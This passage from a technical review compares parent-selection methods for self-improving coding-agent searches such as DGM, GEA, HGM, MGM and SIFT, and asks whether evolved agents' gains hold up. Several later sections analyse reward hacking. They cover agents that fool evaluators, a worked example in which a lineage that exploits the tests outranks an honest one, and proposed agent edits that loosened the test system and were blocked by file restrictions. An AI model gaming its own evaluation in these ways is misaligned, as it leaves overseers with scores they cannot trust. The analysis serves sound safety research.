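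The DGM uses Go-Explore's weighting but not its cells. In Go-Explore, visits to similar screens all count against the same cell. The DGM counts children separately for every agent, so ten near-copies of one agent have ten separate counts.

Suppose two agents have equal scores and no children, so each has a 50% chance of selection. One then has four working children that are nearly identical to it and have the same score. The penalty for having children cuts the parent's weight to a fifth, but each child starts with full weight. The other agent's chance of selection falls to 19%, compared with 17% if there were no penalty. The penalty spreads children over more parents but does almost nothing to stop a family of near-copies from taking over.

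### Ancestry, code and behaviour

Variety can mean that agents descend from different parents, that their scaffolds contain different code, or that they behave differently when they run. A search can have one kind of variety without the others.

Counting children affects only ancestry. It adds branches to the family tree, but as the near-copies show, agents on different branches can have the same code and behaviour. Agents from separate lineages may also make the same change, especially if the same language model writes all the edits. In the Hyperagents experiment with an editable selection rule, agents in all five independent runs arrived at a version of UCB.

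Two agents can have different code but behave the same way, for instance if one has only reorganised its files. Changing a single line in a prompt can also alter how an agent approaches every task. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) found that the best solutions for very different behaviours often have similar genomes, the evolutionary counterpart of code. That research did not involve language-model agents, but it suggests that differences in code are an unreliable measure of differences in behaviour.

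If the aim is to have agents that succeed where others fail, preserving variety in behaviour is the most direct approach. Variety in code still has some value because the next edit starts from the code, so two agents that behave alike may each be one small change away from very different improvements.

The score is a poor description of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley tried novelty search in the hard maze with each robot's fitness as its only description, and it solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Two robots at the same distance from the goal can be in completely different parts of the maze, just as two agents that each solve 40% of tasks may solve different ones. A coarse description worked much better as long as it grouped similar robots together. Novelty search solved the maze consistently even when the description recorded only which quarter of the maze each robot finished in.

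### Keeping the best agent in each cell

MAP-Elites uses coarse descriptions of this kind to decide which agents compete with each other. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the procedure. The designer first chooses a few features that matter, such as an agent's cost per task and the share of its time that it spends on testing. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, and each cell of the grid holds one agent:

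```
fill the grid with some initial agents
repeat:
    parent = agent from a randomly chosen occupied cell
    child  = modified copy of parent
    measure the child's features and score
    find the cell that matches its features
    if the cell is empty or the child scores higher than its occupant:
        put the child in the cell and discard any occupant
```

A cheap agent that rarely runs tests competes only with other agents of that kind. The search picks parents from all occupied cells with equal probability, so the score determines which agent holds a cell but not how often the search picks that cell.

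Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a search that selects only for performance, using both to evolve neural networks that recognise patterns. Over 20 runs of each method, the best networks from MAP-Elites performed better, though Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary. Most networks descended from parents with fairly similar features, but the full lineages of four randomly chosen networks often passed through many regions of the grid. A good design in one cell can therefore depend on an earlier design from a distant cell.

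Each run in that comparison used 10,000 evaluations, whereas the DGM's SWE-bench run produced about 41 working children. Four features with three ranges each would give 81 cells. Most children would land in an empty cell and get in without competition, and choosing parents would be almost the same as drawing from the whole archive at random. Two features with three ranges each would give nine cells, which is more realistic for a search of this size. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) describes two variants that adjust the cells automatically. One moves the boundaries to match the behaviours found so far, and the other divides the space in a way that works better with many features.

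Noise is also a problem here, because an agent that scored well by luck can keep its cell against better ones, and the procedure discards the agents it displaced. A search over expensive agents could store the displaced agents and retest an occupant before using it as a parent.

### Evolving separate islands

A search can divide agents into groups, called islands, that evolve separately, instead of sorting them by behaviour. Agents compete only within their island, so a strong agent cannot immediately crowd out those on other islands. The search occasionally copies good agents between islands or restarts the weakest islands.

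FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024), evolves programs for mathematical problems in separate populations called islands. It regularly clears the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites.

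Islands keep ancestry separate between restarts, but two islands can still find the same solution. They also divide the budget, so eighty children on four islands means twenty per island, while the second drop in score in the DGM's winning lineage came at iteration 56. Islands make more sense for short programs that take seconds to test than for agents that cost hundreds of dollars each.

### Rewarding distance from other agents

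Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, adapt the nearest-neighbour measure from novelty search to coding agents. Their system, GEA, describes each agent by a vector with one entry per test task, which is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not. It then chooses a group of parents:

```
distance(i, j) = 1 - (tasks both solve) / sqrt(tasks i solves × tasks j solves)
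novelty(i)     = average distance from i to its M nearest neighbours
rating(i)      = performance(i) × sqrt(novelty(i))
parents        = the K agents with the highest ratings
```

The first line gives the cosine distance, which takes this simple form when all entries are zeros and ones. It is 0 for agents that solve exactly the same tasks and 1 for agents that have no solved tasks in common. Weng and colleagues used four neighbours and two parents.

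Take the four agents from the earlier examples and give each a vector for the same ten tasks. With so few agents, two neighbours are enough:

| Agent | Vector | Performance | Distances to two nearest | Novelty | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100000000 | 0.20 | 0.293 (B), 0.368 (C) | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| B | 1111000000 | 0.40 | 0.106 (C), 0.293 (A) | 0.199 | 0.179 |
| C | 1111100000 | 0.50 | 0.106 (B), 0.368 (A) | 0.237 | 0.243 |
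| D | 1000011000 | 0.30 | 0.592 (A), 0.711 (B) | 0.652 | 0.242 |

B and C, for example, solve four tasks in common, so their distance is 1 − 4/√(4 × 5) = 0.106. The parents are C and D. Selecting by performance alone would have given C and B, but C already solves every task that B solves, while D is the only agent that solves tasks 6 and 7. The DGM's rule doesn't depend on which tasks an agent solves, so it made B the most likely parent of the four.

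Because the rating uses the square root of novelty, doubling an agent's novelty raises its rating by only 41%, whereas doubling its performance doubles the rating.

Near-copies lower each other's ratings under this rule. If C has a child that solves exactly the same tasks, both end up with a novelty of 0.053 and a rating of 0.115, and the next parents are D and B. This stops a family of copies from taking over, but the best agent can lose its place as a parent because one of its children resembles it. With four neighbours, a single copy has less effect.

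The novelty measure also tends to favour weak agents, which is one reason to multiply it by performance. Two agents that each solve 80% of the tasks must have at least 60% of all tasks in common, so their distance cannot exceed 0.25, while two agents that each solve 20% can be at the maximum distance of 1. The measure rewards inconsistency too, since an agent that happens to solve an unusual set of tasks in one test gets a high novelty score even if it would solve the usual ones next time. And because selection is deterministic, the same two agents will be parents again if both of their children fail to work.

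### What Group-Evolving Agents achieved

GEA also lets the selected parents use each other's history, whereas a parent in the DGM works only from its own. Each parent contributes a record of its past code changes, its attempt at a randomly chosen task that it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. Both parents receive the whole collection, and each uses it to plan and make changes to its own code.

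Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own implementation of the DGM. Both methods used the same language models on the same schedule, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 and finishing with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. With either method, a run produced 60 agents for about $13,000 on SWE-bench and 40 agents for about $1,500 on Polyglot.

| Result | DGM | GEA |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, SWE-bench | 56.7% | 71.0% |
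| Fifth-best agent, SWE-bench | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Best agent, Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent | 9 | 17 |
| Key tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Average iterations to repair a planted bug | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The count of tools is the most informative result. The DGM had discovered the four tools that its best agent lacked, one of them by iteration 9, but its archive kept them in branches that never contributed to that agent. In GEA, five of the best agent's tools originated in different parents. The number of ancestors is weaker evidence, because it rises automatically when every child draws on two parents.

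These results do not show that the novelty term helps. GEA differs from the DGM both in how it chooses parents and in what the parents share, and Weng and colleagues report no ablation (a run with one component removed) that separates the two. That would require a run that shares experience but selects parents on performance alone. The test with planted bugs shows that a working example makes a bug easier to fix, but it doesn't test the novelty term, because the researchers themselves grouped the faulty agent with a sound one.

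The headline scores may also come from different sets of tasks. The DGM's 56.7% corresponds to 34 of 60 tasks, while GEA's 71.0% fits 355 of the full 500 but no whole number out of 60. The scores for the third-best and fifth-best agents do fit 60 tasks, and GEA leads by 15 and 13 points in those comparisons. GEA's advantage on SWE-bench is probably real, although each method seems to have had only one full run.

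Sharing may eventually reduce the variety it relies on. GEA's three best SWE-bench agents all have the same three early improvements in their history. Weng and colleagues expect the benefits of sharing to grow as the archive becomes more diverse, but 30 rounds are too few to tell whether the archive would keep getting more diverse.

### Variety does not correct a faulty evaluator

All the practical methods above still rely on the score. In MAP-Elites, an agent that cheats its way to a higher score displaces the honest agent in its cell. Its children may do the same in other cells, until the grid holds many different kinds of cheat. Such an archive looks diverse by any measure. In Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system for generating diverse attack prompts, a diverse archive did fool its evaluator. Islands slow the spread of cheating, but the next restart copies the programs with the highest scores,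 including any that cheat.

A novelty bonus can make the effect of cheating worse, because passing a task dishonestly when no other agent can solve it increases both performance and novelty. Suppose that agent D in the worked example solves only task 1 honestly and passes tasks 6 and 7 by fooling the tests. With an accurate evaluator, its rating would be 0.063, the lowest of the four, and the parents would be C and B. The two false passes raise its rating to 0.242 and make it a parent.

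Searches that explore widely also have more opportunities to find loopholes. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, describes a version that learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards in Montezuma's Revenge, because losing a life carried no penalty. It often had no lives left when it reached the treasure room at the end of a level, and a bug in that version of the game stopped it from continuing. The researchers had to end each game at the first death. Go-Explore also exposed another bug in the game that no earlier method had scored highly enough to trigger.

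Variety does help researchers recover from cheating. The DGM's archive still contains the honest ancestors of an agent that cheats, so a researcher who discovers the cheating can restart from them. Standard MAP-Elites may already have discarded those ancestors.

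## Judging a parent by its descendants

An archive can keep weak agents in case they prove to be stepping stones, but the search still has to decide which agents should have more children, and their own scores are a poor guide. The system in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), which evolves algorithms for training language models, kept three parents in each of 21 comparable rounds. In 11 of those rounds, the parent whose lineage produced the strongest descendant was not the one with the highest score. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent had the stronger best descendant, about what would be expected by chance. All these parents had already passed a selection step, which narrows the differences a score could reveal. Still, the result agrees with *Beneath the Surface*, in which the top scorer did not produce the largest average improvement in any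 of the four pools Wang and colleagues studied.

A search can also choose parents by how their existing descendants have performed, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) does. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who called a lineage a "clade".

### The quantity HGM tries to estimate

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, define an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) by the best agent that its lineage will contain when the budget runs out:

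```
CMP(a) = expected true score of the best agent in a's lineage at the end of the search
```

The expectation averages over all the ways the rest of the search might go. An agent that solves few tasks can have a high CMP if it is good at producing better agents, or at producing agents that go on to produce better ones.

The HGM paper proves that a search with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as a proof-based Gödel machine. A Gödel machine only decides whether to continue from the parent or the child, so agents outside the chosen lineage no longer matter, and CMP is exactly the value of each choice. For simplicity, the proof assumes that only the final agent counts, proofs use none of the budget, tests are repeatable and every self-modification uses one unit of budget. HGM has only an estimate of CMP, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

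One agent from HGM's experiments also casts doubt on the last assumption. It had rewritten its code to carry out several self-modifications whenever the search requested one. This ability could make a lineage more productive without changing how many benchmark tasks the agent solves.

### Pooling results and drawing a parent

HGM estimates CMP by adding up test results across a lineage. Let S be the number of tests that the agent and all its descendants have passed, and F the number they have failed:

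```
estimate(a) = S / (S + F)
draw(a)     = random value from Beta(τ × (1 + S), τ × (1 + F))
parent      = the agent with the highest draw
τ           = total budget / remaining budget
```

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a rate between 0 and 1. It narrows around the average as tests accumulate, so a lineage with few tests can get a high draw even if its average is modest. Choosing the lineage with the highest random draw is called Thompson sampling. The factor τ rises from 1 at the start to 2 when half the budget remains and 10 when a tenth remains, which makes the draws less random towards the end.

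Suppose that agent E passes 40% of its tests and agent F passes 50%, but E's two children are better than F's:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Lineage total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8 of 20 | 31 of 60 | 52% |
| E's first child | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| E's second child | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| F | 10 of 20 | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| F's first child | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| F's second child | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 30% |

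Early in the search, E gets a higher draw than F about 93% of the time. If the draws used only each agent's own tests, E would win about 27% of the time. Because each agent has two children at this point, the DGM's rule would favour F by nearly two to one. By halfway through the budget, E's chance of getting the higher draw rises to 98%.

All six agents take part in the draw, and both of E's children are still more likely than E to be chosen as the parent. The first child wins about half the time, the second just under a third, and E about 15%. F and its children together win about 1%. The pooled count therefore matters most for abandoning weak lineages and deciding when to return to an ancestor. A new agent has no descendants, so HGM can evaluate it only by its own tests.

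The estimate is an average, whereas CMP depends on the best descendant, so a lineage with one excellent agent and four poor ones could have a high CMP and a low estimate. HGM reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often, which gives their results more weight in the average. The Beta distribution also treats all tests in a lineage as evidence about a single rate, although they come from different agents. If the lineage has many tests, the distribution can be narrow even when the quality of the lineage's next child is very uncertain.

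*Beyond the Node* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) applies HGM's pooling to programs for routing and similar optimisation problems, but gives less weight to results from more distant descendants. This makes sense because a distant descendant owes more of its performance to changes made after the ancestor.

Crediting parents with their children's success can also go wrong. In one task described in *Organon*, the search scored a lineage by the better of the parent's score and its best child's score. A parent with a 1.13x speedup stayed ranked above a candidate with a 2.85x speedup, and the batch produced the task's two worst results. The agent running the search then cut the influence of children's scores to 5%. Under a maximum, one successful child can keep its parent near the top indefinitely, while under HGM's average, later failures count against the parent.

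### Testing an agent or creating a new one

The DGM tests each new child on a fixed batch of tasks. A child that fails its first nine tasks still takes the tenth, even if an older, more promising agent could use another test. HGM separates the two decisions. At each step it either creates a child or runs one existing agent on one task. It creates a child whenever

```
(number of tests so far)^α ≥ number of agents
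```

and otherwise runs a test. To choose which agent to test, it repeats the Beta draw using only each agent's own results. Wang, Piękos and colleagues set α to 0.6. A higher value produces more agents but leaves fewer tests for each:

| α | Agents after 200 tests | Agents after 800 tests | Average tests per agent after 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 55 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 41 | 108 | 7 |

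A search that ran 60 tests on every agent would cover only 13 agents with the same 800 tests. HGM covers about four times as many, but the standard error of a 40% score on 15 tests is nearly 13 points. That error is tolerable for choosing parents if the lineage has many more tests, but such a score is a weak basis for choosing the final agent.

HGM therefore picks its final agent cautiously, choosing the one with the highest value at a low percentile (apparently the first) of its own Beta distribution. An agent that has passed all 4 of its tests gets a value of about 40%. One that has passed 32 of 35 gets about 75%, so HGM prefers it despite its lower pass rate.

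Running many jobs in parallel introduces another error. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so an agent with few completed tests looks better than it is. Wang, Piękos and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks before their scores fell quickly, and the effect had nearly disappeared after 50 tests. Most agents in an 800-test run get fewer than 50. Waiting for a whole batch to finish before counting any of its results could reduce the bias.

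### How well lineage results predict later success

To test the idea, Wang, Piękos and colleagues looked back over the finished search trees of HGM, the DGM and SICA. They compared each method's estimate for an agent with the highest score that any of its descendants had reached. The weighted correlations count predictions more heavily when they rest on more tests:

| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
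|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM: own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM: lineage results | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

If an agent's lineage total included its best descendant, the total would already contain part of what it was meant to predict. For this comparison, HGM therefore leaves out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant. Its figures show how well the agent's other branches predict that descendant's score, which is a fairly demanding test.

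The gap between methods is less certain than it looks in the table, because the correlations come from three different search trees. The rows for SICA and the DGM both use the agent's own benchmark score as the predictor, yet their weighted correlations on SWE-bench differ by 0.16, so the choice of tree matters a lot. HGM's unweighted correlation on SWE-bench is only 0.07 above SICA's, though its lead on Polyglot is much larger.

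The comparison also uses all the results available at the end of each run, whereas the search had to choose parents when they had few or no descendants. The correlations show that branches from the same ancestor tend to do similarly well, but they don't show how early HGM could have recognised a productive agent.

### HGM's scores and running time

All three methods began with the same agent and had 800 tests each. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 modified the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini powered them during tests, while two Qwen3-Coder models filled these roles on Polyglot.

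| Method | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | run broke down | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM leads narrowly on both benchmarks. The SWE-bench scores correspond to 34 of 60 tasks for HGM and 32 for the DGM, and the Polyglot scores fit 18 and 16 of 59. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that the SWE-bench figures come from single runs. It also notes that nobody has compared HGM's evolving agents with a fixed starting agent that makes every modification, so the benefit of self-modification within HGM is unmeasured.

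The saving in computing time is much larger. The DGM used 2.4 times as much as HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as much on Polyglot. Every method was allowed the same number of tests, so most of the saving probably comes from HGM's scheduling, which starts a new job as soon as a processor becomes free. A DGM with the same scheduling might close much of the gap, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of lineage estimates from the other changes. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

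In a larger run, HGM used 8,000 tests on the full set of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than the best human-designed agent then listed for that model.

### Using other lineages to guide the edit

HGM changes which agent becomes a parent, but the parent still works from a single failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps HGM's sampling rules and gives the parent more to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, use three kinds of edit:

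- Clonal mutation works from one failure, as in HGM.
- Reaction-norm mutation shows an agent its attempts at two different tasks and asks for a change that addresses a shared weakness.
- Cross-lineage hybridization compares attempts by two agents from different lineages at the same task, at least one of which failed.

When all three are available, the search chooses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the others 45%. The comparisons use attempts already stored in the archive, so they need no extra tests.

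The argument for comparison starts from an idealised agent with L parts, each either right or wrong. A task depends on k parts and fails if any of them is wrong. One failure leaves k suspects. If two failures share a cause, the suspects are the parts that both tasks use, and their average number is

```
1 + (k - 1)² / (L - 1)
```

With 100 parts and 5 per task, two failures reduce the number of parts that could be at fault from 5 to about 1.2. This reduction depends on the failures sharing a cause, and real failures may not. Liu and colleagues also simulated MGM, but they set the advantage of comparison by hand, at up to twice the normal chance of a successful fix. When they set it to zero, MGM performed like HGM.

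Hybridization also changes which agent becomes the parent. The sampling rule picks an agent, and the search then finds another that has tried the same task. If only one of them solved it, the search edits the one that failed and adds the child to that agent's lineage, even if the sampling rule picked the other. The search can therefore extend a weaker lineage instead of a more promising one, which gives the weaker lineage a chance to improve.

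In one case, an agent learned to treat tests as strict requirements for function names, expected values and error messages, which let its lineage solve a JavaScript chess exercise. Hybridization passed the lesson to a separate lineage that was still failing the exercise, and the resulting child solved it.

Liu and colleagues compared MGM with HGM using the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each run had 200 tests and produced 24 agents:

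| System | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| HGM | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| MGM | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| MGM without reaction-norm mutation | – | 79.7% |
| MGM without hybridization | – | 74.6% |

The Polyglot result is impressive, and the best agent also solved 210 of the full set of 225 tasks (93.3%). On SWE-bench, MGM leads by only three tasks out of 60. An appendix also gives 61.7% for what seems to be the same SWE-bench result, so the SWE-bench result needs particular caution.

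The reduced versions are harder to interpret. Without hybridization, MGM scored below HGM, even though it still had an extra kind of edit. Reaction-norm mutation may help only in combination with hybridization, or the results may vary a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

MGM was also designed to test agents more often on tasks that some agent had already failed, which would make comparisons between lineages easier to find. But the reported setting gives those tasks a weight of 1, the same as any other task, so this feature had no effect in the experiments and cannot explain the gains.

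More evidence may not help much if the model cannot work out why an attempt failed. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised for programming but weaker at general reasoning, MGM reached 41.7% on SWE-bench and HGM 40.0%, a difference of one task.

### Ranking agents before testing them

Lineage estimates become useful only after children have been created and tested. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) presents SIFT, a system that first obtains a signal that takes less compute. A language model judge compares the code of two agents and picks the one more likely to perform better, without access to any benchmark tasks or results. SIFT uses the judge to compare each new agent with up to ten strong ones from the archive.

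The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into a ranking, combines the verdicts. It gives each agent i a strength θᵢ such that

```
P(judge prefers i to j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)
```

SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts. It adds a small number of imaginary wins and losses to every pair, so that an agent with one lucky win doesn't get an extreme value. The search then chooses parents by rank:

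```
weight = exp(-(judge rank + score rank)) / (1 + times chosen as parent)
```

The best rank is 0. An untested agent borrows its parent's score until its own tests finish, so it can have children straight away.

This rule strongly favours the leaders. If the judge and the scores agree on the order and no agent has yet been a parent, the top agent gets about 86% of the draws. It falls behind an unused runner-up only after seven turns as a parent. The rule's penalty, unlike the DGM's, also counts attempts that produce a broken child. Removing the penalty lowered the final Polyglot score from 35.1% to 30.1% in one setting.

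Ten comparisons by the judge, GPT-5.4, cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost $6. On the full Polyglot benchmark, SIFT raised the score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 35.1%, compared with 30.7% for the original DGM. Three further runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The comparison with the DGM is not exact because Fu and colleagues also used a newer model to modify the agents. SIFT without the judge, which reached 29.8%, is a fairer baseline.

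SIFT's reported lead over HGM is smaller, 31.1% to 30.5%, with about a third less CPU time. The two scores probably come from different sets of tasks. SIFT's 31.1% is 70 of the full 225 tasks, while HGM's 30.5% matches a whole number of tasks in the 59-task subset but not in the full set.

Repeated tests on other benchmarks give better evidence about the judge. In a run on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the top-scoring agent solved 19 of 50 tasks during the search and the judge's choice solved 18. Fu and colleagues then ran both on all 89 tasks three times. The top scorer averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%, while the judge's choice averaged 36.7%. The judge had identified that the top scorer's main improvement, a checking step, was off by default. On SWE-bench, the top scorer from a run without a judge fell from 51.7% during the search to an average of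 42.2% in three repeat tests.

The judge's ranking correlated more strongly with actual Polyglot scores when it was given complete files as context (0.68) than when it was given only lists of changes (0.40). On TerminalBench, a weaker judge, GPT-5, ranked the whole archive about as well as GPT-5.4 but ordered the top five agents no better than chance. It would be reasonable to use a cheaper, weaker judge for most comparisons and a stronger one, along with more tests, for the final choice.

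Fu and colleagues also criticise HGM for testing agents on different random tasks, because an agent that happens to get easy ones looks better than it is. SIFT tests every agent on the same 50 tasks, which makes scores easier to compare, but the whole search can then adapt to those tasks. The judge is also biased towards conservative changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a judge that consistently favours familiar edits can suppress the unusual branches that an archive is meant to preserve.

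### Whether lineage selection is safer

Wang, Piękos and colleagues suggest that measuring productivity across lineages could help researchers design safer self-improving AI. Their method protects against one kind of error, which is mistaking luck for ability. If an agent passes four extra tests out of 20 by luck, its own score rises by 20 percentage points, but the estimate for a lineage with 80 tests in total rises by only 5.

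That protection depends on errors being independent. Suppose one agent honestly solves 40% of tasks but has found an exploit that passes a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise fail. Its measured score is 55%. If its descendants inherit the exploit and are no better or worse otherwise, the whole lineage scores about 55%, and extra tests only confirm that figure. An honest lineage that solves 45% then loses more often as evidence accumulates:

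| Tests in each lineage | Passes, cheating lineage | Passes, honest lineage | Chance that the cheating lineage gets the higher draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 73% |
| 80 | 44 | 36 | 90% |
| 320 | 176 | 144 | 99% |

These figures keep τ at 1, but in a real run τ would rise and make the search favour the cheating lineage even more. HGM also gives more tests to agents that pass more of them, so the cheating agents contribute more results to the pool. Choosing the final agent cautiously doesn't help, because that protects only against having too few tests.

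HGM's correlations cannot rule this out either. If several branches inherit the same exploit, their scores will agree just as they would if the branches shared a real improvement. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or adversarial edit can persist in descendants. Their hybridization could also carry an exploit into a lineage that did not inherit it.

SIFT's judge is a partly independent check because it reads the code instead of the scores. It might spot an obvious exploit, just as it spotted the disabled checking step. But it is instructed to assess which agent is likely to perform better and whether the code is correct, not whether the agent earns its score honestly. During the Polyglot runs, the model's proposed changes sometimes included relaxing the test system, for example by allowing more time or more retries. Fu and colleagues used file restrictions to block those changes rather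 than leaving the decision to the judge.

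## Testing whether the gains hold outside the benchmark

The agent that wins a search will usually score lower in a fresh test, even if no agent cheats and the marking is correct. Some of the drop occurs because luck raised the winning score, and some because the agent overfitted to the tasks used for selection. Researchers can measure both effects by testing the final agent under conditions not used in the search. The results so far range from large gains on a new benchmark to no gain.

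### Why the winning score is too high

A test score combines ability with luck, so choosing the highest score favours lucky agents as well as able ones. If 80 people each toss a fair coin 60 times, the highest count will be about 39 heads, but the person who got it will still average 30 heads in another 60 tosses.

For an agent that truly solves about half its tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. If a search compares n equally good agents whose errors are independent, the best score will be too high by an average of

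```
excess = z(n) × standard error
```

where z(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 agents, 2.16 for 40 and 2.43 for 80.

| Equally good agents | Excess on 60 tasks | Excess on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 40 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 80 | 16 points | 9 points |

Only about 41 of the DGM's children on SWE-bench reached the 60-task stage, so the middle row is closest to its situation.

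Agents in a real archive differ in ability, so a high score partly reflects real skill. If true ability varied between agents with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the same as the testing error on 60 tasks, the best of 80 scores would be about 22 points above the average agent. Half of that gap, 11 points, would be luck.

Giving every agent the same tasks also lowers the figure. The standard error of 6.5 points includes luck in which tasks are chosen and luck in how an agent performs on them. An easy set raises every agent's score, so it gives none an advantage. That leaves the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, which is small if the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails most of them. If an agent always solves 20 of the 60 tasks, never solves another 20 and has an even chance on each of the rest, its scores would vary by 3.7 points between tests. The best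 of 80 identical copies would then score about 9 points too high instead of 16. With the 1.7 to 4.8 points of variation that *Beneath the Surface* reports, the best of 80 copies would score 4 to 12 points too high.

Shared tasks create a different bias, however. Two agents can be equally good at programming in general but suit different tasks, and the search will select whichever suits the 60 in its set. Only new tasks can reveal this bias, because the selected agent will do well again if the same tasks are rerun.

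Retesting the leading agents corrects their scores less when the search keeps their old results. The DGM tests its leaders on 140 more tasks and combines those results with the results from the first 60. If luck made an agent's first score 16 points too high, the combined score is still about 5 points too high. The 140 new results alone would give a fair estimate, as long as nobody uses them to choose between agents.

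Luck on this scale is too small to explain the DGM's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, but it can explain many of the differences of a few points between competing methods. It may also explain why the top scorer in one SIFT run scored more than nine points lower in repeat tests.

The DGM's Polyglot result allows a rough check. The best agent solved 30.7% of the full benchmark, which includes the 50 tasks that guided the search, where it had scored 38.0%. If it solved the same 19 of those tasks again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. The same calculation gives 14.3% for the first agent. By this estimate, the search doubled the agent's score on the other tasks, but the gain was 14 points, compared with 24 on the tasks that guided the search.

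### A search whose gains shrank in testing

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger search with a similar shortfall. The probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the probe's design. It tried about 2,500 programs and ranked them by a weighted average of error rates on validation data.

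On separate test data, the weighted error fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the evolved one. The improvement was substantial, but smaller than Kramár and colleagues had expected from the scores during the search. They link the shortfall to noise. A probe's performance depends partly on its random starting weights, and they believe a large early gain in the search came from lucky weights. To reduce this noise, they trained each design several times with different starting weights before scoring it.

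Noise may not be the only cause, because the test data also differed deliberately from the validation data. The overall error rate hides large changes in both directions:

| Error on test data | Starting design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 43.4% | 27.6% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
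| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards. The score that guided the search left out the last three kinds of error in the table, and two of them got worse. A single held-out average would not have shown this, which is a reason to report results separately for each kind of task.

Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small search, tracking measures that the search does not optimise, and finding out why they lag before paying for a larger run. They also simulated a simplified search, with assumed amounts of true improvement and measurement noise, to decide whether reducing the noise was worth the cost. Anyone planning an agent search could run a similar simulation before spending thousands of dollars.

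### How far the DGM's gains carried over

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each of their two main runs with other models and on the other benchmark:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
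| SWE-bench | Polyglot | apparently o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | apparently Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

The models marked "apparently" are inferred from the first agent's scores, which match those models' results elsewhere. If the inference is right, the two tests on a new benchmark also used a different model.

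The Polyglot score of the agent evolved on SWE-bench is the best evidence that the DGM found general improvements. That agent solved 65 of the 225 Polyglot tasks, four fewer than the agent evolved on Polyglot. The two benchmarks differ so much in languages and format that fitting the SWE-bench tasks is very unlikely to explain its gain on Polyglot.

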